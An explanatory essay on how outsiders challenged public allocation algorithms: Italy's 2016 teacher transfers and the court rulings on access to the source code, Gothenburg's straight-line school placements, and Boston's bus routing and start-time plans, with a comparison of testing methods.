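Outsiders have challenged allocation programs in Italy, Sweden and the United States, with very different levels of access. Italian teachers won a court order for the source code of a program that had posted them around the country. A mother in Gothenburg sued her city without access to the code and lost. In Boston, researchers published their method for setting school hours, and parents protested about the hours rather than the mathematics.

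### Italian teachers sent to distant posts

For the 2016/17 school year, Italy's education ministry ran a special nationwide round of transfers, after a reform gave many teachers permanent jobs. Teachers ranked the areas where they wanted to work, and a program assigned each teacher to one. A distant post could be correct, since colleagues with a better claim might have taken the nearer ones.

In Tribunale di Napoli (2017), a labour court judge in Naples set out how the rules ranked these claims. The rules divided teachers into four phases, A to D, mainly by when and how the state had hired them. The ministry had to complete each phase before starting the next. Within a phase, certain teachers took precedence, such as those with a disability or a disabled child. The rest followed in order of score, from highest to lowest, with ties going to the older teacher.

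These rules give no total to minimise, but a tester can still use them as an oracle. If Anna would rather have the area that Bruno got, and her claim to it ranks above his, the assignment breaks the rules. Economists call this "justified envy", the term Cavallo and Doğan use in *When Geography Shapes Preferences*. To find a case of it, a tester needs the two teachers' phases, precedences, scores and results, and Anna's preferences, but not the program.

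The Naples case began with a teacher of mathematics and physics who had a provisional post in the province of Messina, in Sicily. She listed 100 areas, starting with Messina, then the rest of Sicily, then Calabria, on the nearby mainland. On 4 August 2016 she learned that she was going to an area in the province of Naples that was not on her list. She found in the ministry's published transfer lists that at least three colleagues in phase D, the phase after hers, had got areas in Sicily or Calabria that she had asked for. Some had a score of only 7, lower than hers.

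She complained to the ministry without success and then went to court, where the ministry did not appear. In March 2017 the judge issued an urgent order requiring the ministry to reconsider her request ahead of everyone in phase D and everyone with a lower score.

Nobody has published a reliable count of such errors. Cavallo and Doğan report that the education minister told parliament in September 2016 that about 3,000 teachers, or 2.4% of applicants, were going to court over violations of their priority. According to AlgorithmWatch, a trade union estimated that at least 5,000 assignments were wrong. The minister's figure leaves out teachers who were wronged but did not sue, and may include some who sued but had not been wronged. Tuttoscuola's *Dalla A alla Z* (2016) records that the ministry defended the program but admitted some errors in its application.

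### The dispute over the source code

The Gilda, a teachers' union, asked the ministry for the algorithm. On 15 September 2016 it received a memorandum from HPE Services, the company that had written the program. The first five pages restated the rules, and the rest outlined three steps: preparing the data, assigning areas and schools, and publishing the results. The union's lawyer objected that the outline left out some conditions in the collective agreement on transfers, and asked for the source code. The ministry refused, arguing that source code was not an administrative document and that copyright protected it.

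The regional administrative court in Rome rejected both arguments in TAR Lazio (2017). It found that the program alone had determined where each teacher would work. The software therefore counted as an administrative act, and the people it affected had a right to see it. Most of them could not read source code, but they could hire someone who could. The court held that copyright prevents others from exploiting a program commercially, but does not prevent people from inspecting and copying it to defend their rights. The union could use the code only for that purpose. The memorandum was no substitute for the code, partly because one side in the dispute had supplied it. The court gave the ministry 30 days to hand over the code.

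The judges also reasoned that no one could assess whether the code contained programming errors without full knowledge of it. That is broadly true of finding an error's cause. But ten days before the court published its judgment, the Naples judge had found a clear breach of the rules from lists that anyone could read.

### What the reviewers could check

Four engineers from a group of computing experts at two universities in Rome examined the code for the union. Molise Tabloid published the union's statement, which quotes the engineers' report at length. Phase A was in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and the other three phases were in C. The engineers described the program as bloated, redundant and hard to maintain, and thought that several programmers with different habits had worked on it over time. The union concluded that the algorithm could not have worked properly.

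The quoted passages do not prove this. A long and confusing program is more likely to contain errors, but it may still give the right answers, and COBOL's age is not a fault. In those passages, the reviewers do not identify an instruction that sent a teacher to the wrong place.

They also lacked much of what they needed to find one. Some lines of code were missing, and so were some files that the code referred to. For phases B, C and D, they had no description of the database that held the program's inputs and results. They could not tell whether the ministry or the contractor had prepared the teachers' data and run the program. They wrote that these omissions irreversibly undermined any complete check. The union had won the right to white-box access, but its experts could read only part of the program and could not run it as the ministry had.

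A more useful order would also have covered the supporting files, the data format, a record of who ran the program and with what settings, and a way to run it on the real inputs, all of which a reviewer needs. Testing was also possible without the ministry's code. The Lazio court had noted that the rules left no room for discretion, so a tester with every teacher's application and score could have written a second program and compared its results with the ministry's. This would have produced the missing count of wrong assignments, but it would have required sensitive data, because a teacher's precedence can reveal a disability in the family.

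### A fault in the rules themselves

Even an algorithm that follows the rules exactly can violate teachers' priorities. Cavallo and Doğan studied the ordinary round of transfers, in which around 100,000 Italian teachers apply each year. A teacher can ask for a single school or for any school in a town, district or province. The national agreement favours the teacher with the more specific request, even if that teacher has a lower score, as long as the more flexible teacher could still go somewhere else in their region.

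This example is adapted from the paper. Schools 1, 2 and 3 each have one free place, and Schools 1 and 2 are in the same town. Anna asks for any school in the town, and Bruno asks for School 1. Carla's first choice is School 3 and her second is School 2. Dario wants School 3.

1. Anna and Bruno both come up for School 1. Anna has the higher priority there, but Bruno gets the place because School 2 is still free for Anna.
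2. Dario has a higher priority than Carla at School 3 and gets the place.
3. Carla moves on to School 2, where she has a higher priority than Anna. Anna now has to stay in her old post, although she outranks Bruno at School 1.

If Anna had asked only for School 1, she would have got it. The rule therefore penalises teachers for being flexible. Cavallo and Doğan quote a teacher from an online forum who had heard this and was trying to find out which schools had places.

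The fault is in the agreement itself, so an engineer who compared the program with the agreement would not find it. Cavallo and Doğan propose a replacement rule that still takes advantage of flexible requests but never leaves a teacher in Anna's position. They did not recalculate the 2016 transfers. The agreement's rule does not explain what happened to the Naples teacher, whom colleagues from a later phase had overtaken, but it may help to explain why, by the minister's account, 1,000 to 1,200 cases had reached the courts in a typical earlier year.

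The courts found another fault in the rules for 2016. Teachers who support disabled pupils normally had to stay in that kind of post for five years. The special transfer plan waived a three-year restriction for other teachers but not the five-year one for support teachers, who therefore could not apply for ordinary posts. The courts held that this was unequal treatment, and discovering it did not require seeing the program.

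### The burden of proof

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), ruled on two school algorithms in 2019. Its *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), from April, concerned the program that had assigned newly recruited teachers in 2015. Some experienced teachers had been sent to places they had never asked for, while colleagues with lower scores later got the posts they wanted. The court encouraged public bodies to automate such routine decisions, but only if people can find out who made the algorithm, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it applies and what data it uses. Judges must also be able to review the whole process, including how officials entered and handled the data.

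In May 2019, the lower court, TAR Lazio, held in *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* that if the administration doesn't state its reasons, neither the person affected nor the judge can follow how it reached its decision.

The 2016 transfers came before the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato) in December. The ministry argued that the algorithm was just its instructions in mathematical form. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the court replied that the ministry had only assumed that the program's operations were lawful. An administration must always prove this and explain it in technical terms, including at least what instructions it gave and how the program worked. The teachers in the April case had proved particular breaches of the law, but here the court held that the procedure was defective because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts. It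 also rejected the defence of commercial confidentiality, because a company that supplies software for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require.

This puts the burden of explanation on the party that has the code. It doesn't show how many teachers got the wrong post, and an administration could lose such a case even if its program had made no mistakes. But the ministry could have avoided losing by explaining the program, which the teachers had no means of doing.

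The ministry has since abandoned the 2016 algorithm, according to *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, 2020). In 2020 the ministry introduced another, for teachers on short-term contracts. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system* describes a serious flaw. If a teacher missed out on one vacancy, the program treated them as having dropped out and did not consider them for later ones. Teachers with lower scores could then get those posts. The Gilda again asked for the files, did not receive the part it needed for a technical analysis, and went to court, even though the earlier rulings had established a right to the code.

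### School places across the river in Gothenburg

The Gothenburg algorithm that gave children places in schools miles away in 2020 measured distance in a straight line, although a wide river runs through the city. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), the announcement of a talk by the researcher Charlotta Kronblad, more than 1,000 of the 12,000 placements put children in schools where they would not have gone if the program had followed Swedish school law. In a later article for the think tank FEPS (2025), Kronblad refers to harm to thousands of children.

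An example shows how measuring distance in a straight line can go wrong. Ella lives on the north bank of a river and Nils on the south bank. Each bank has one school with one free place, and the nearest bridge is three kilometres west of Ella's home.

| | Straight line | On foot |
|---|---|---|
| Ella to the north school | 1.5 km | 1.5 km |
| Ella to the south school | 1 km | 7 km |
| Nils to the north school | 1 km | 10 km |
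| Nils to the south school | 1.5 km | 1.5 km |

A program that minimises the total straight-line distance will send both children across the river, for a total of 2 km instead of 3. A solver could supply a valid certificate that no allocation has a shorter straight-line total. On foot, the children would travel 17 km between them instead of 3.

When parents in Gothenburg complained, the school administration told them that they could appeal against their own child's placement. Individual appeals are a poor remedy for a fault in the program, because a successful appeal helps one child but leaves the same error in the other placements. By then, another child may also have the place that the first should have had.

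Kronblad, a former lawyer whose 12-year-old son was among the children affected, sued the city instead. The court gave her the burden of proving that the city's use of the algorithm was unlawful, but she did not have the code, and she lost.

Her position was worse than that of the teacher in Naples, who could look up her competitors' results and scores. A parent with only their own child's decision and a map can prove that the walk is long, but not that the placement broke the rules, because every nearer school may have filled up with children who had a stronger claim. Proving that would require the other children's addresses and placements. With those, a tester could calculate both distances for every child and see which of them explained the placements, without reading the code. Under the reasoning of the Italian Council of State, the city would have had to explain the program itself.

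Kronblad, Essen and Mahring (2024), in *When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms*, used the case to study how institutions respond when an algorithm causes harm. They argue that both the algorithm and the conduct of the public bodies around it threaten justice. According to their research centre's summary, SCDI's *When justice is blind to algorithms*, an organisation that ignores an algorithm's harmful effects helps to turn it into a black box for which nobody is accountable. Kronblad was a party to the dispute, so she is not a neutral witness, but the study had two other authors and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It explains why the error was so hard to challenge but does not recalculate the placements.

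The chapter on the case in *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025) calls the algorithm "miscoded". A reviewer with the code could probably have found the straight-line formula within minutes, but would have had to know that the law required something else to recognise it as a fault.

### Boston's buses and school hours

Boston's school district invited outsiders to find a better way to plan its bus routes before it had a dispute. It held a national competition in the winter of 2016, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* outlines the winning method, which assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and then assigns buses to the routes. In the summer of 2017, the district used the method to cut its fleet by 7%. In *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes*, Bertsimas,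 Delarue and Martin put the reduction at 50 buses and the saving at $5 million a year.

The 74, an education news site, reported that the program did in 30 minutes what had taken ten employees 3,000 hours. Two years later, the district was running 2,800 bus trips, nearly 400 fewer than before. These figures are good evidence that the new routes are better than the old ones, but they don't show how far the new routes are from the best possible ones.

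The researchers also developed a method for choosing school start times, which affect how many buses a district needs. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses may be able to serve all three. The three start times can be assigned in six ways, and if the buses can get from any school to any other in time, all six cost the same. The district then can't use bus costs to decide which school should start at 7:30.

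There were other objectives besides cost. Bertsimas and colleagues cite medical evidence that early starts harm teenagers. But if the high school in this example can't start at 7:30, one of the other two schools must, unless the district pays for more buses. The researchers designed their method to show a district such trade-offs and let it choose between them. The method searched for good timetables by making repeated small improvements, so it couldn't give parents a certificate that no better timetable existed, even though the researchers had published their reasoning.

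In December 2017 Boston's School Committee unanimously approved a reform of school start times. Families protested, and the district shelved the new timetable. It continued to work with the researchers on bus routes, according to K-12 Dive, so the savings it reported came from better routing, not new start times.

Bertsimas later said of the opposition that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". This is partly true, because a parent sees how a change hurts their own family more easily than how it helps thousands of teenagers. But a parent can understand the benefit and still object to their family being worse off. K-12 Dive reports that parents elsewhere have worried about after-school activities, transport and meal times when schools proposed new hours.

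Without finding any error in the program, a tester could have helped before the vote by listing how far each school's start time would move and comparing the changes across neighbourhoods and age groups. They could also have rerun the program with a limit on how far any school's hours could shift, say 45 minutes, to see how many more buses that would take. To repeat the routing, an outsider would have needed pupils' addresses as well as the published method. Boston families stopped the timetable without any of this because they could see their own school's new hours before the change took effect. In Italy and Gothenburg, people learned what the program had done only when they received its decision.

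### Which test would have found which fault?

The three disputes involved four different kinds of fault or objection, and no single method of testing would have found them all.

| Problem | Reading the code | Data on outcomes | Calculating the answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2016: teachers in a later phase overtook others | Might show the cause, if the code was complete | Shows the breach, and did so in Naples | Shows how many teachers got the wrong post |
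| Italy, yearly transfers: the rule penalises flexible requests | Shows only that the program follows the agreement | Shows teachers who lost out to others with lower priority | Reveals nothing unless the tester also tries a different rule |
| Gothenburg: straight-line distances | Shows the formula, but not that the law forbids it | Shows the long walks, with a map | Reveals nothing unless the tester uses walking distances |
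| Boston: who has to change their hours | Reveals nothing about whether the burden is fair | Shows which schools and families would have to change | Shows what a gentler timetable would cost |

Recalculating the answer is the strongest check on whether a program followed its instructions, but a tester who copies the city's distances or the ministry's rule will copy the fault too. Reading the code has a similar weakness, and in Italy it also required a lawsuit. Data on outcomes would have revealed something useful in every case, but only the Italian ministry had published enough for one person to prove a breach. Its lists reduced privacy by showing colleagues' scores and destinations. A city could hardly publish the addresses of 12,000 children, so an independent tester would have to examine them in confidence.
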